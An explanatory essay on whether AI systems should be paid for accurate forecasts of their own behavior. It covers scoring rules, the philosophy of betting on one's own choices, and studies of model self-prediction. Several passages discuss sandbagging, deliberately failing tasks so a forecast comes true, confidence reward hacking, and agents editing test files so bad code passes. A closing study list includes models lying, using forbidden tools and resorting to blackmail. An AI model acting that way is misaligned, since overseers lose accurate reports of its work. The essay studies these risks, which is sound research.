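# Should AI systems be allowed to stake value on forecasts of their own behavior?

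## What is a staked self-forecast?

A staked self-forecast is a prediction that an AI system makes about its own future behavior, with a gain or loss for the system that depends on the prediction's accuracy. It combines two familiar practices. Weather services have graded their forecasters for more than a century, and a good grading scheme gives forecasters a reason to report what they actually expect. People also stake money on their own conduct, to hold themselves to a diet or to persuade a customer that the work will arrive. The AI system both makes the forecast and carries out the behavior it forecasts.

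Suppose a software company is about to give 100 repair tasks to a coding agent, an AI system that does programming work on its own. Each task has automated tests that the repaired code must pass. Before the agent starts, the company asks it what share of its repairs will pass, and it says 70%. Once the results are in, the company pays the agent according to how accurate the forecast was, and it pays no bonus for repairs that pass.

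A forecast here is a probability for a single event or a rate for a batch of events. A self-forecast is a forecast that a system makes about its own future behavior. The stake is whatever the forecaster can gain or lose depending on the forecast's accuracy. The company is the principal, the person or organization that asks for the forecast and pays for it. The forecast helps the company plan. If 30 tasks are going to fail, it needs engineers free to fix them, and if 70 are, it should probably use another agent.

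The case is realistic, except perhaps for the fee. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software repairs. With one of the three models tested, agents that reviewed the finished repairs put the chance that a repair was correct at 77% on average, but only 22% of the repairs were correct. Nobody paid those agents for accuracy, and doing so might have helped.

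### Why honesty pays when the forecaster has no control

The company needs a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a payment. If it pays in proportion to the probability that the agent gave to the actual result, the agent can earn more by exaggerating its confidence. Under this formula, an agent that forecasts a 70% chance of passing a task earns 70 cents if the task passes and 30 cents if it fails. If the true chance of a pass is 70%, that honest forecast earns 58 cents a task on average, while a forecast of 90% earns 66 cents and a forecast of 100% earns the most, 70 cents. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the same linear payment also fails for forecasts of continuous quantities.

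A proper scoring rule is a payment formula without this flaw: an honest report maximizes the expected payment, provided the forecaster cannot affect the event. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The best-known example, the quadratic rule, comes from a three-page article by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out what the grading scheme would reward than to work out the weather, and ended up "playing the system". In the version that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use, the forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome and then receives

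score = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where pᵢ is the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. A coding task has two outcomes, pass and fail. If the true chance of a pass is 70%, the payments come out as follows.

| Reported chance of a pass | Score if the task passes | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
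| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

For the 70% report, the squared probabilities are 0.49 and 0.09, which sum to 0.58. A pass therefore earns 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 and a failure earns 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02. If the agent passes seven times in ten, it averages 0.58. With the same pass rate, an agent that reports 90% earns more on each pass but loses 0.62 on each failure, so it averages 0.50.

Nothing hangs on the choice of 70%. Write q for the true probability of a pass and p for the reported one. The expected score is 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − p² − (1 − p)², which rearranges to

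q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The terms containing only q depend on the event, not on the report. The report p matters only through the last term, a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between p and q and is zero only when they are equal. The honest report, p = q, is therefore better than any other. The same algebra holds if q is only the forecaster's belief. A forecaster with mistaken beliefs still expects to do best by reporting them, so the rule rewards honesty but does not make the beliefs more accurate.

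The same formula can score a forecast for a whole batch, because the company can treat "70% of the 100" as a 70% forecast made 100 times. Brier showed that a forecaster who repeats one number scores best when that number equals the observed frequency. At a dollar a point, with 70 passes, the agent that said 70% collects $58 and the agent that said 90% collects $50. Larger errors cost much more. An agent that forecast 77% and then passed 22 tasks would collect about $5, but it would have collected about $66 if it had forecast 22%.

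The proof assumes that the forecaster maximizes its average payment and has nothing else to gain or lose from its answer. An agent that wins more work by looking capable has a reason besides the payment to say 90%. The proof also assumes that q does not depend on what the forecaster says or does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that honest reports generally no longer earn the most when a forecast can influence the outcome.

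### Forecasts, intentions and promises

"I will pass 70 of these 100 tasks" could express a forecast, an intention or a promise. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes intentions from estimates of the future by the justification a speaker would give for them. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who says this is predicting if they would back it up with evidence, such as a term of missed lectures, but stating an intention if they would back it up with a reason for failing, such as wanting to annoy a parent.

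Anscombe also imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has. A self-forecast is like the detective's list, except that the agent is both detective and shopper. If the agent forecasts 70 passes and achieves 60, the mistake is in the forecast, whereas if it had intended to achieve 70, the mistake would be in its work.

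What a person intends to do can differ from what they expect to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) describes someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful they are, does not believe that they will. Many philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing one will do it, and some of them would say that this person intends only to try. Still, asking whether someone intends to do something is different from asking how likely they are to do it, and a principal who wants a forecast is asking how likely.

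A promise involves an obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Promises* (2008), the obligation is voluntary, on many accounts the act of promising is enough to create it, and the promisor owes it only to the person who received the promise. That person can ordinarily release the promisor. A forecast is only more or less accurate, and no one can release the forecaster from it. If the agent had promised at least 70 passes and delivered 90, it would have kept its promise. But a forecast of 70% would have been poor, and it might have left the company's engineers idle.

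A self-forecast also differs from a forecast of someone else. A rival firm that predicts the coding agent's pass rate has only outside evidence, mostly the agent's record. The agent may know things about itself that the record leaves out, and it can affect the result. A forecaster can have the first advantage without the second. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecasting agent ran on the same underlying model as the agent that did the repairs, so it had access to whatever the model knew about its own weaknesses, but it could only read the code, not change it.

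### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of choice

An AI system can forecast whether it will succeed at a task or whether it will break a rule, but the two outcomes depend on different things. The coding agent's 70% is a forecast of ability, made on the assumption that the agent will try. The uncertainty is about whether it is skilled enough to do the tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked a range of language models for forecasts of this kind before the models attempted programming problems, and every model overestimated its success rate.

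Suppose instead that the company has told the agent never to edit the test files, since an agent can make bad code pass by weakening the tests. The company now asks the agent how likely it is to edit them anyway. This is a forecast of choice. The answer depends mainly on what the agent will decide when a task is going badly and it could edit the tests, and hardly at all on its skill.

Forecasts of ability and forecasts of choice overlap, because an agent can choose to fail a task it is able to pass. Any agent with some ability to hide can sandbag, which means deliberately forecasting or performing below that ability. An agent can therefore lower the outcome of an ability forecast at will but can raise it only as far as its skill allows. With a forecast of choice, it can usually make either answer come true.

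### What an AI system can stake

The coding agent's fee could take several forms, and they differ in who is worse off when the forecast is bad.

The form closest to current practice is reward in training. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model produce many outputs, score each one, and adjust the model toward the outputs that scored well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer, minus the squared difference between its confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under ordinary training, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%).

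They had to rule out a strategy in which a model gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, reports zero confidence in it, and is therefore perfectly accurate about itself. Under their formula, a well-calibrated answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so a surely wrong answer earns nothing. This protection comes from the point for being right, which the coding agent's fee lacks. Later work suggests that the balance is delicate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) allows the reward for correctness to vary with the stated confidence, and reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets. Reward hacking means collecting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Developers also use the quadratic rule directly. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a model built for very fast decisions,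 and uses exactly the formula above as the reward where the training data record what happened after an action.

In training, the model's loss is an adjustment that makes similar reports less likely in future, though "loss" may not be the right word for this. No money is involved. If the adjustment teaches the model the wrong lesson, the developer bears the consequences.

Researchers can also tell a model that something is at stake. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of work contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing it, in effect an even-odds bet on the model's own success. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half. A model that accepted or declined every contract would therefore expect zero profit, while one with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract offered. The dollars were notional, but they evidently still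 guided the models' choices. The models chose roughly as a rational bettor with the same estimates of success would have, and did badly where those estimates were too high.

A principal could instead reward accurate forecasts with budget or permissions. The company might give an agent with an accurate record more computing time, or let it merge code without human review, and withdraw these after bad forecasts. Withdrawing them limits what the agent can do, but the company also loses, since it gets less work out of the agent. This counts as a stake only if permissions depend on the accuracy of past forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues consider a different arrangement, in which code is accepted automatically if a reviewing agent's estimate is high and goes to a human if it is low. That would be sensible with a well-calibrated agent, but on its own it gives an agent that wants its code accepted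 a reason to inflate its estimate.

The stake can also be money belonging to the operator, the business that runs the agent. Suppose a contractor's agent forecasts a 70% pass rate to a client, and the contract reduces the contractor's pay if the forecast is inaccurate. The contractor loses the money. This affects the agent only indirectly, through instructions to be careful with the money or the prospect that the contractor will retrain or replace it.

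A market position again changes who bears the losses. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes the basic type, which pays, say, $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents corresponds roughly to a 60% probability. The coding agent might buy, at 60 cents, a contract that pays if at least 70 of its tasks pass. If fewer pass, whoever funded its trading account loses the 60 cents. If 70 or more pass, its 40-cent profit comes from other traders, who did not request the agent's forecast.

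Lastly, a stake can be a forfeitable deposit, or bond, which its owner loses if the promised behavior doesn't happen. A bond might make an AI system's promises more believable. People already make similar commitments. In 2010, two of the people behind Beeminder, a company that sells commitment contracts, each agreed to pay a friend or relative $2,000 if they missed a set of fitness and productivity goals that summer. According to Beeminder's *The Theory And Practice Of Predicting One's Own Behavior*, they sold the right to collect for $65 each, a price that implies a 96.8% chance of success. Both succeeded. The money was meant to change their behavior, and by their own account their odds would have been much worse without it. If an AI system breaks its promise, the loss falls on whoever owns the deposit, which will be the developer or the operator unless the system has something of its own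 to lose.

An agent can make its forecast accurate through self-knowledge or through steering, which means changing its behavior or the event it forecast so that the forecast comes true. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that forecasts no passes and then passes no tasks scores the full 100 points, whether it lacked the skill or failed every task on purpose.

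## Can an agent have betting odds on its own choice?

An agent that forecasts that it will pass no tasks and then fails them all on purpose has won a bet on its own choice. Philosophers have argued about such bets for decades, mostly with human bettors in mind. They disagree about whether an agent can have act probabilities, which are probabilities that it will take the options it is still deciding on. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that it makes no sense to ascribe act probabilities to a decision maker. Isaac Levi came to agree, and summarized the view as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

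The question matters most when an AI system forecasts its own choices. If Spohn and Levi are right, a coding agent that is deciding whether to edit the test files may have no honest answer when the company asks how likely it is to edit them.

### What the price of such a bet measures

The argument rests on an old way of measuring belief. Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy it or sell it at $90. Their betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and this method treats that rate as their probability of rain. The method works only if they would buy and sell at the same price, and if the rate stays the same when the payout changes.

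Now suppose the bet is about the bettor's own choice. An agent can take option A, worth $10 to it, or option B, worth $12. Without a bet, it takes B. Someone then offers it a ticket that pays $5 if it takes A. If it buys the ticket for c dollars and takes A, it ends up with 10 + 5 − c dollars, so it does better than $12 at any price below $3. It will therefore buy the ticket at any such price and take A. Its apparent betting rate on A is 3/5, or 60%, and a different payout would give a different rate. But the agent was going to take B before the offer and A once it had the ticket, so it never thought the chance of A was 60%.

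| Payout if the agent takes A | Price below which it buys | Apparent betting rate |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1 | 33% |
| $5 | $3 | 60% |
| $10 | $8 | 80% |
| $100 | $98 | 98% |

The most the agent will pay is always $2 less than the payout, because it gives up $2 by taking A. That price measures the gap in value between the options, not the agent's odds of taking A. Selling prices don't measure those odds either. The agent will sell the $5 ticket for anything above zero, because it can keep the money and take B as planned, even though it would have paid almost $3 for the same ticket.

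Rabinowicz spells out Spohn's brief argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* He takes an agent's probability for an event to be its betting rate, which is a ratio of price to payout. A winning bet on an option adds its net gain (the payout minus the price) to the option's value, and the agent is certain to take whichever option is then worth most. Its willingness to bet therefore depends on the net gain rather than the ratio. The agent above would pay $2.50 for the $5 ticket but not $1.50 for the $3 ticket, although the ratio is the same. So it has no betting rate for A and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for A either.

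Levi treats the bet and the act as a single choice. Suppose an agent is choosing between A and B, prefers B, and can buy a ticket that pays out if it takes B. It can buy the ticket and take B without losing money, as long as the ticket costs no more than it pays. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to the full payout, which makes its betting rate for B equal to 1. If that rate is a probability, the agent is certain that it will take B. Levi adds that nobody can treat as open an option they are certain they won't take, so A was never available. The same reasoning applies to every choice, which leaves a theory of rational choice with no bad options to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that agents have probabilities for the acts they are choosing between.

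### Incoherent, or merely useless?

Rabinowicz read Spohn and Levi as claiming that an agent with betting rates for its own options contradicts itself. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that neither had said so. On Levi's account, the contradiction arises only for someone who also insists that principles of choice must sometimes exclude an available option. He and Spohn claim instead that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts have no use in deliberation. The agent takes the option it values most, however probable that option was beforehand. It could still have such probabilities, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

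A principal might find this reassuring, because the company wants the forecast for its own planning and can use it even if it doesn't help the agent decide. But Levi also says that act probabilities cannot be used to calculate the expected value of options, and a proper scoring rule relies on that calculation. Levi does not discuss scoring rules, but if he is right, his argument is a stronger objection to staked self-forecasts than to unstaked ones, at least when the forecaster is also the one deciding.

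### Replies and defences

Spohn's argument assumes an agent that is certain to follow through, and Rabinowicz objects that buying a ticket on A is not the same as deciding to take A. Suppose the agent pays $2.50 for the $5 ticket. It ends up with $12.50 if it follows through, but only $9.50 if it slips back to B. Without a ticket it could have had $12, so buying is better only if the chance of following through is above five in six. An agent with doubts about itself therefore needs a probability for its own action before it can decide whether to buy. Levi answers that an agent can't have such doubts about its options, since an option is by definition something the agent is sure to carry out if it chooses it. By this strict standard, going to the gym regularly is not an option for someone who buys a membership but might not go.

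Rabinowicz grants that offering a bet can change the probability it is meant to measure. An agent that was unlikely to take A becomes likely to take it when the ticket is generous enough. He concludes that bets are a bad way to measure the agent's probability, not that the agent has none. This seems right to me for the numbers above, since the agent could have been nearly sure that it would take B before anyone offered it a ticket.

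Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not change the agent's motives. The agent agrees to trade a ticket at a stated price without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. Suppose the ticket pays $5 if the agent takes A, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it will. The ticket is then worth $1 to the agent. At any other price, either buying or selling loses money on average, so an agent that guards against the worst case agrees only at $1, and that price reveals the 20%. Rabinowicz admits that the arrangement is fragile, because any hunch about whether it will buy or sell gives the agent a reason to take A or to avoid it.

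In 2002 the philosopher James Joyce went further and argued that deliberation requires an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains Joyce's view that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling. As an act A comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that it will decide on A, and this confidence is itself evidence that it will. Deliberation ends when the agent is certain what it will do. Joyce still agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. But a stake that earns the agent money if its forecast proves accurate gives it an ordinary financial reason to do what it said it would probably do.

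Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that the thesis damages the foundations of probability theory because it leaves gaps where probabilities should be. Suppose a diner gives herself a 50% chance of ordering red wine tonight. If the thesis holds, that probability vanishes when she starts to deliberate and a new one appears once she has chosen, though neither change comes from updating on evidence in the usual way. The gaps also spread to events that depend on the choice. Someone choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, whose wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, can have no probability that she will worry. The thesis also has the strange result that onlookers may give odds on the choice while the person choosing, who has better evidence, may not.

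Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. A detective was 75% confident at noon that the butler did it, found new evidence over lunch, and is still thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. They also give a deeper reason for the gap, which they call transparency. People who are asked whether they believe it is raining think about the weather, not about their own minds. Similarly, a hotel guest who is asked at breakfast "Will you have toast?" thinks about whether to have toast, and the answer is an order. The guest can answer the same question about tomorrow with a forecast. Liu and Price think much of the disagreement is about words, since Joyce counts a growing intention as a belief and Levi does not.

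Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* defends a milder view, that deliberation complicates prediction. It compares two people who want to run a marathon. The first has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The second always keeps hers, but has to win a place in a lottery with a 30% chance. A bookie should offer the same odds on both. The first runner would still be wrong to treat her 30% like a lottery, because giving up is under her control, and thinking otherwise could make her more likely to give up. She shouldn't ignore her record either, since she can use it to judge how much support she will need. Vavova accepts that the runner can take the bookie's view if she only wants to know what will happen, though the drawback is that she would be treating herself as a stranger. A principal also wants the bookie's view from a coding agent that forecasts its own behavior.

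### When the forecaster is not the one choosing

These arguments concern an agent that forecasts and decides at the same moment. An AI system can split the two jobs between separate runs of the same model, called instances, each of which sees only what the operator gives it. None of the philosophers above applies the debate to this case, so its consequences for AI forecasters must be inferred.

Suppose one instance makes the forecast on Monday and another does the work on Tuesday. Levi doesn't object to forecasts of later choices, and says an agent can regard its future choices as it regards other people's. Frank Ramsey, who founded the betting theory of probability in the 1920s, thought this was possible "only by dissociating one's future self". When the forecast and the work are done by separate instances, much of that dissociation already exists.

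A bet on a later choice can still distort that choice, because the later agent has a reason to win the bet. Rabinowicz considers a bettor who forgets the bet immediately, and so acts without that reason, but he worries that such bets are pure fiction. With an AI system, the operator can easily arrange one by withholding the forecast and the stake from the acting instance. But the forgetting may be incomplete. If the acting instance knows that its developer routinely pays for accurate forecasts, it can consider what it would have forecast, and it has a fair chance of guessing correctly because the same model made the forecast.

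A separate copy could make its forecast while the acting agent is deliberating. Liu and Price imagine a digital assistant that predicts its owner's choices from past purchases and restaurant bookings. They deny that the assistant is part of the agent, since it shares no responsibility for the decision. By that test, a copy that only forecasts is an observer and can assign a probability to the agent's choice, as any other observer can. But when the company asks it "How likely are you to edit the tests?", the copy may respond as the guest does at breakfast, by working out what it should do. An answer of 0% would then express a decision that the copy cannot carry out.

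A forecast of a rate is less closely tied to any one decision. If the agent says that it will edit the tests in 5 of the next 1,000 tasks, it is not yet deliberating about any of those tasks, and its record is evidence about all of them, as with the runner's 30%. The difficulty returns if the agent settles on a policy while making the forecast, such as never editing tests, because it has then chosen the rate. It also returns if the agent keeps count as it works and uses the last few tasks to make the total match its forecast.

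The thesis is less of a problem for forecasts of ability. As Rabinowicz notes, it forbids only unconditional probabilities for options, so an agent can have a probability of passing a task given that it tries. But only the price at which the agent would buy a bet on passing would reveal that probability. An agent with a 70% chance of passing if it tries, and nothing else at stake, would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it passes. It would also sell that ticket for a cent, because it could then fail on purpose and owe nothing.

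### Betting against a good predictor

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers a ticket seller who, unlike the sellers in the examples above, has special insight into the buyer. The paper criticizes causal decision theory, under which an agent judges an option by what taking it would cause. Under the main rival, evidential decision theory, an agent judges an option by what it could expect on learning that it had taken that option.

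Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a very accurate predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. An evidential theorist takes only the opaque box and probably gets $1,000,000. A causal theorist takes both, because the choice cannot change what is already inside, and probably gets $1,000.

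Causal theorists can say that the predictor simply rewards people who think differently, so Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a causal theorist could walk away without loss but pays to play. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, 25 cents less than its price.

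A causal theorist buys anyway. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities, in the buyer's view before choosing, that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The buyer values that box at $1.50 or more, and so expects a profit of at least 50 cents. Once the buyer has paid, the choice is evidence that the box is empty, and the buyer regrets the purchase.

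The seller can profit with much less skill. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer expects at least $1.05 from the better-looking box but gets 94.5 cents on average. People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

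A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. The buyer foresees buying a box on Tuesday and losing 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money. He predicts his own choice when deciding on Monday, but when he makes that choice on Tuesday, he ignores the evidence it gives him about the boxes.

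The buyer could try to avoid losing money in several ways. He could toss a coin, which the seller cannot predict, and would then make 50 cents on average. But she can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts or sees a coin toss. He could insist on an option that still looks best once he knows he has chosen it, but no such option exists, because choosing either box makes the other look better and declining suggests that both are full. He could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday, which saves him the 20 cents but doesn't help him with the single offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in a buyer who uses a range of probabilities and judges each box by the worst of them, because he would decline.

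In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists must rely on the probabilities they had before deliberating. He prefers a version of the theory in which a choice has to be best by the agent's probabilities at the moment of choosing. On this version, the buyer should stay undecided, and the buyer profits if the seller cannot predict how the indecision will end. If she can predict it, there is no stable choice. Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying in that case, but he could also understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle which to choose.

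Other replies question whether the buyer's behavior is a defect. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, had already argued that people can rationally choose what they know they will regret, provided their probabilities reflect all the available evidence about what their acts will cause. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, shows that a risk-averse causal theorist can play safe in a closely related case. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer is risk-neutral, so this reply changes one of their assumptions. They call their example a devastating counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory, but Schwarz's reply suggests more narrowly that the buyer goes wrong by using out-of-date act probabilities. That reply does little to help a buyer whose indecision is itself predictable.

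An AI system could easily be such a buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. A seller with access to the same language model could run it on the offer first to see what it tends to do. An agent that bets against its developer, or anyone else who can run copies of it, should therefore treat its own inclination to take a bet as evidence of what the other side expects.

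This kind of prediction works because the buyer doesn't learn the result. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that a free agent's choice will not always be predictable, even if the agent does not randomize and the predictor has full information about it. For example, a prediction can fail because the agent hears it and does the opposite.

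## How well do language models predict what they will do?

If a company asks a coding agent how likely it is to edit the test files, the agent will give a number. Researchers can check that number by putting the same model in the same situation many times and counting how often it edits them. Models have forecast some simple behavior well, but most of their forecasts are about as accurate for other AI assistants as for the model that made them.

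### How researchers test a self-forecast

Researchers usually describe a situation to a model, or show it the exact prompt, and ask what it would do. Then they put the model in that situation in a fresh conversation and record its behavior, often repeating the run to measure the rate of each behavior. The forecast is accurate if it matches what the model did.

An accurate forecast may contain no information specific to the model that made it. An agent that forecasts it would never delete a customer's database without permission is probably right, but anyone who knows how AI assistants behave would have said the same. The test therefore needs a control forecast of the same behavior, from a source with general knowledge of AI assistants but no inside knowledge of this one. Self-specific knowledge is whatever makes the model's own forecast more accurate than the control.

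The easiest control is to compare a model's self-predictions with the score from always giving the most common answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. A model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always saying no, so they counted only the improvement over that strategy. Even strong models failed some questions that looked easy. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a small exercise would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did. Stricter controls compare the model's forecast with another model's forecast, the answer to the same question about a typical AI agent, or the measured behavior of other models.

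Much of this research is about privileged access, meaning a model's ability to find out something about itself that an outsider can't. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add that the model's method must be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a person who wakes up and reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept. The reading is about that person, but anyone else in the room could have read it. They also asked four models to judge their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own text than on other models' text. After being asked to write a crazy sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was.

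### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked a model to predict small properties of its next answer, such as the second character of its continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options when advising a business. The model had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. Much of the later work builds on this experiment.

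Before they were trained on examples of their own behavior, models predicted it about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. Both then predicted the first model's behavior on kinds of questions left out of the training. If models learn about themselves only from examples, neither should predict better than the other.

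Models trained to predict their own behavior were more accurate than other models trained to predict it. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. Models also estimated the probabilities of their own responses more accurately. On one task, Llama's estimates differed from the actual frequencies by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 21.3 points for the model trained to predict Llama. But models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

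These results may simply reflect how similar the models are. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes this objection to a paper by Song and colleagues, which found that models predicted themselves no better than this resemblance would lead one to expect. If they are right, a model closely related to the coding agent could forecast the agent's behavior almost as well as the agent could.

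Lindsey takes a position between these two. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but he does not think the results show that models are aware of their own processing. Binder and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, in which the model silently works out the answer it would give and then identifies the property it was asked about. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a simulation would count as privileged access, but not as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such.

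A principal has little reason to care whether a forecast comes from introspection or from a silent rehearsal, because both are equally useful. The length of the rehearsal matters more, since a model can perhaps work out the first few words of a reply before giving it but can't silently run through two hours of software repairs.

Later experiments have had mixed results on whether models predict their own behavior better than other models do. Zeng and colleagues trained pairs of models to forecast how often an edit would change an answer, and found that a Qwen model predicted a Llama model better than Llama predicted itself, although another pair did show an advantage for self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no advantage in Qwen and Llama models trained on claims about themselves and about each other. These negative results come mostly from models with about 8 billion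 parameters, much smaller than the Llama model that Binder and colleagues used. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in their study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points, so size might explain part of the difference in results.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outsiders predict its behavior more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint about the right option, were removed from the prompt. The training examples came from an earlier version of the model that behaved slightly differently. Where the two versions behaved differently, the model's statements matched its current behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.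 The effect reversed when the training did nothing to keep the model's behavior close to the original. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) reviews this literature and calls the question unresolved.

### Forecasting rates of behavior

The company's question about test files concerns a rate across many tasks, not the second character of a reply. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of this kind on a large scale. They used nine evaluations, which measured how often a model:

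- abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees
- picks a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- treats applicants differently by age, race or sex
- lies under pressure
- uses a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaks an airline's booking policy for an insistent customer
- hands such a customer over to a human
- answers exam questions correctly
- resorts to blackmail, leaks or worse when its goals are under threat

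The study tested twelve entries. Six were small and medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a reasoning mode.

Each evaluation covers a range of conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the model forecasts how often it will abandon a correct answer in that subject. The main measure is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in step with the behavior, and 0 means they don't indicate where the behavior is more common. Forecasts can get this pattern right and still all be too low, so the table also gives the average miss and average bias in percentage points.

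| Source of the forecast | Correlation | Average miss | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 | 25 | −19 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | 27 | −7 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 | 23 | −9 |
| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact items | +0.28 | 24 | −2 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact items | +0.35 | 22 | −8 |
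| Average measured behavior of other models | +0.53 | 18 | −1 |

When given only a description of the situation, models could barely predict where they would misbehave more. They predicted better when shown the exact test items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking about the model itself. The difference between the two results, +0.24 and +0.28, could easily be chance. Models' forecasts correlated at +0.27 with their own behavior and at +0.25 with other models' behavior.

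A record of a model's behavior didn't help that model forecast itself any better than it helped another model. Given its own measured rates in some conditions, a model scored +0.19 when forecasting the rest, while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored +0.28 with the same record. A company that logs its agent's behavior could therefore give the log to a different model and expect a forecast at least as good as the agent's own.

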